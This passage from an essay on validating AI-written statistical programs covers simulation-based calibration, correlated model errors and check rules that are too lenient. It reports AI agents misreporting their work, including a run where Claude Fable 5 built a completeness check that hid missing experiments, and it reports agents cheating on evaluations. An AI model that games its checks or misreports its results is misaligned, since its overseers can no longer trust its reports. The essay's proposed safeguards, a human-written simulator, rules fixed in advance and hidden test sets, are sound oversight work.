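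An easy improvement is to have the AI write the simulator in a new session, from the plain-language description alone. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried something similar with five language models and ten real bugs in a Java library. The models wrote tests from a description of the intended behaviour, without seeing the code, and the tests followed the description more closely than the faulty code. The study is small, and results varied a lot between bugs and between models.

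A new session protects against slips, such as typing a variance where Stan expects a standard deviation. It helps less with an ambiguous phrase like "a noise of 4", which the same model may misread twice. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems and let groups of programs vote on each answer. Groups of three programs by one model achieved only 27% of the reliability improvement that voting would have produced if the programs had failed independently, and rewording the prompt made almost no difference.

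### Does another company's model help?

In the same study, groups that mixed different models achieved only 44% of the possible improvement. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.91 for five, and the programs were even more likely to fail together on unusual inputs.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program and found that the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by coding agents. Of these, 48 passed an initial screening and then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. A common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

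SBC catches a mistake only if the second author does not repeat it, and the experiment gives a rough idea of how often programs share mistakes. Of the 48 programs, 21 failed at least once. Faulty programs from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs (65%), compared with 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different agents. On average, a faulty program had exactly the same failures as about a quarter of the other 47, so comparing it with one of them at random would probably have hidden the fault about one time in four. These faults were subtle enough to survive the screening, so cruder mistakes might be easier to expose.

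Models from different companies also share mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

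It is unclear whether better models will make more independent errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than weaker ones. The results may differ because the first study used questions with a few fixed answers and the second used code, which can go wrong in many ways. A model's confidence isn't a reliable guide to whether it is right. On a set of 46 questions in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence.

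The table shows what each arrangement is likely to expose. Its entries are judgements based on this evidence, not measured rates.

| Source of the simulated data | Slip in the program | Misread description | Wrong description |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program itself | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Same model, after reading the program | Often missed | Often missed | Missed |
| Same model, from the description alone | Usually exposed | Often missed | Missed |
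| Another company's model, from the description alone | Usually exposed | Sometimes missed | Missed |
| A person who knows the instrument | Usually exposed | Usually exposed | Often exposed |

A person can also confuse a variance with a standard deviation, but may know things the description leaves out, such as how far apart repeated readings usually are.

### Checks that are too easy to pass

Even an independent simulator is of little use if the check is lenient. An agent that has to finish a task may run too few simulations or accept a wide range of results without intending to deceive. The table shows how much the strictness of the check matters for the mistyped `normal(theta, 4)` when the simulator is correct. Each rule accepts a program if the coverage of its 90% interval falls in the stated range.

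| Simulated data sets | Accepted coverage | Correct program passes | Mistyped program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88–92% | 97% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 85–95% | 94% | 58% |
| 20 | 85–95% | 75% | 63% |
| 100 | 80–98% | over 99% | 97% |
| 100, with up to five attempts | 85–95% | over 99% | 99% |

With 20 data sets, the rule barely distinguishes the two programs. If the agent may rerun a failed check with new random numbers, for up to five tries in total, the faulty program almost always passes. Rerunning is tempting because even a correct program fails the second rule 6% of the time.

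Choosing easy true values has a similar effect. If the analyst sets θ to 0 in every simulation, the typical error is 0.24 for the mistyped program and 0.45 for the correct one, so the mistyped program looks better. Dropping failed fits can also hide faults, unless the decision to drop a fit depends only on the simulated data.

AI agents often check their own work too leniently. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, set the research directions and the conditions for success. Of the 135 follow-ups, 114 failed an integrity check. In 90, the text didn't match the code, and 85 contained numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. GPT-6-Astra did best, passing on 11 of its 15, while six of the nine agents failed on every one.

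The researchers also read 64 of the runs and found lenient self-checking in 58. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned experiments at two settings, but its launch script left out four of those planned at one setting. It then built its completeness check from the script's list, so the check missed the same four experiments and reported that 41 of 41 had finished.

The number of failures depends on which model judges the papers. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had a model from another company judge 30 of them again, and it passed twice as many as the original judge. They also checked 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand, and about four in five of the unsupported ones were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. The equivalent in SBC would be a report on the final program that shows an earlier version's rank histogram.

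Agents also misread weak evidence. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), agents wrote and reviewed papers for twelve weeks. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported null results, they treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. An agent that reasoned this way about 20 simulated data sets would declare the mistyped program correct more often than not.

Some agents deliberately take shortcuts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The UK AI Security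 Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

These rates may not carry over to statistical work. If they did, the chance of at least one case of cheating in 20 independent analyses would be 57% at a rate of 4.1% per analysis, and 15% at 0.8%.

### Dividing the work

A person can keep control of the check without writing the statistical program. One workable arrangement is:

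1. A person writes the simulator, or reads it line by line if an AI drafted it.
2. Before the first fit, the person fixes how to draw the true values, how many data sets to simulate, which quantities to rank and what counts as a pass.
3. The agent writes the program and tests it on its own simulated data as often as it likes.
4. A script that the agent can't edit runs the final program on parameter sets that the agent has never seen.
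5. The same script logs every fit, including those that crash.

A person's time is best spent on the simulator because it is usually much shorter than the fitted program. For the ten readings, it takes two lines of Python, `theta = rng.normal(0, 1)` and `y = rng.normal(theta, 2, size=10)`. A simulator only has to follow the steps that produced the data. For each of Modrák's animal counts, it picks a subspecies and draws a number, while the fitted program has to add up the probabilities of the count under both subspecies.

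People who know the instrument but can't read Python can also use Cook and colleagues' suggestion of comparing the simulator's output with known values. An AI can draft the simulator and run such tests, but someone still has to supply the expected values. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) similarly concludes that writing a correct specification for AI-written code still needs a human.

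Fixing the rule in advance keeps it from being gradually loosened. For the ten readings, the person might require 1,000 data sets with true values drawn from the prior, coverage between 88 and 92%, and uniform ranks for θ and the log-likelihood. The rule should also state what happens after a narrow failure, because a correct program will sometimes fail. Gandy and Scott's multi-round test is one existing procedure for this. If the agent thinks the rule is unsuitable, it can ask for a change, and the person can record the reason.

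Hidden parameter sets protect against an agent that tunes the program to its own test. The script gives the program only the simulated data, collects the posterior draws and compares them with the true values, which it stores separately. If the program fails and the agent revises it, the simulator can easily produce a new hidden set, whereas held-out real data run out. The person should count the attempts, since each one gives a faulty program another chance to pass. Hidden sets can't reveal an error in the simulator, because the simulator generates them.

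Each line of the log should record the version of the program and the simulator, the random seed, the true values, the ranks, the sampler diagnostics and whether the fit counted towards the result. Anyone can then recompute the result and see how many runs came before the successful one. In the study Maier describes, the agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. Other agents recomputed headline findings from those files and reproduced every claim they tested.

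Reconstructing such links afterwards is much harder. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote software that searches an agent's files for the source of each number in a paper. It confirmed 85 numbers, only 23% of those it examined. People judged 78 of the 85 to be traceable, but most of the numbers the software didn't confirm were traceable too.

### Is a person's time worth the cost?

The main objection to having a person read each simulator is that people use AI analysts to save time. At 15 minutes per simulator, 100 analyses would take 25 hours of reading. Language models are cheap by comparison. Xu and colleagues spent less than $60 on commercial models for all their experiments on writing and repairing programs. Ron and colleagues argue that coding agents make it cheap to produce many versions of a program. In their experiment, letting three versions vote cut the average number of failures per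 million inputs from 387 to 131, although the versions shared many faults.

By the same logic, models from three companies could each write a simulator from the description, with no person involved. That would probably expose most slips. It wouldn't help when the description is wrong, and it would help less when all three models misread it the same way. Adding models doesn't guarantee a better answer. In the study of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

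Analyses with the same design can share a simulator, so a person doesn't have to read a new one each time. A laboratory that takes ten readings a day needs to check its simulator once, and again whenever the instrument changes. For routine work, two AI models from different companies could write simulators from the same description, with a person reading them only if SBC passes with one and fails with the other. This saves most of the reading but misses cases where both models make the same mistake. If a wrong answer would have serious consequences, a person should read the simulators even when the SBC results agree.
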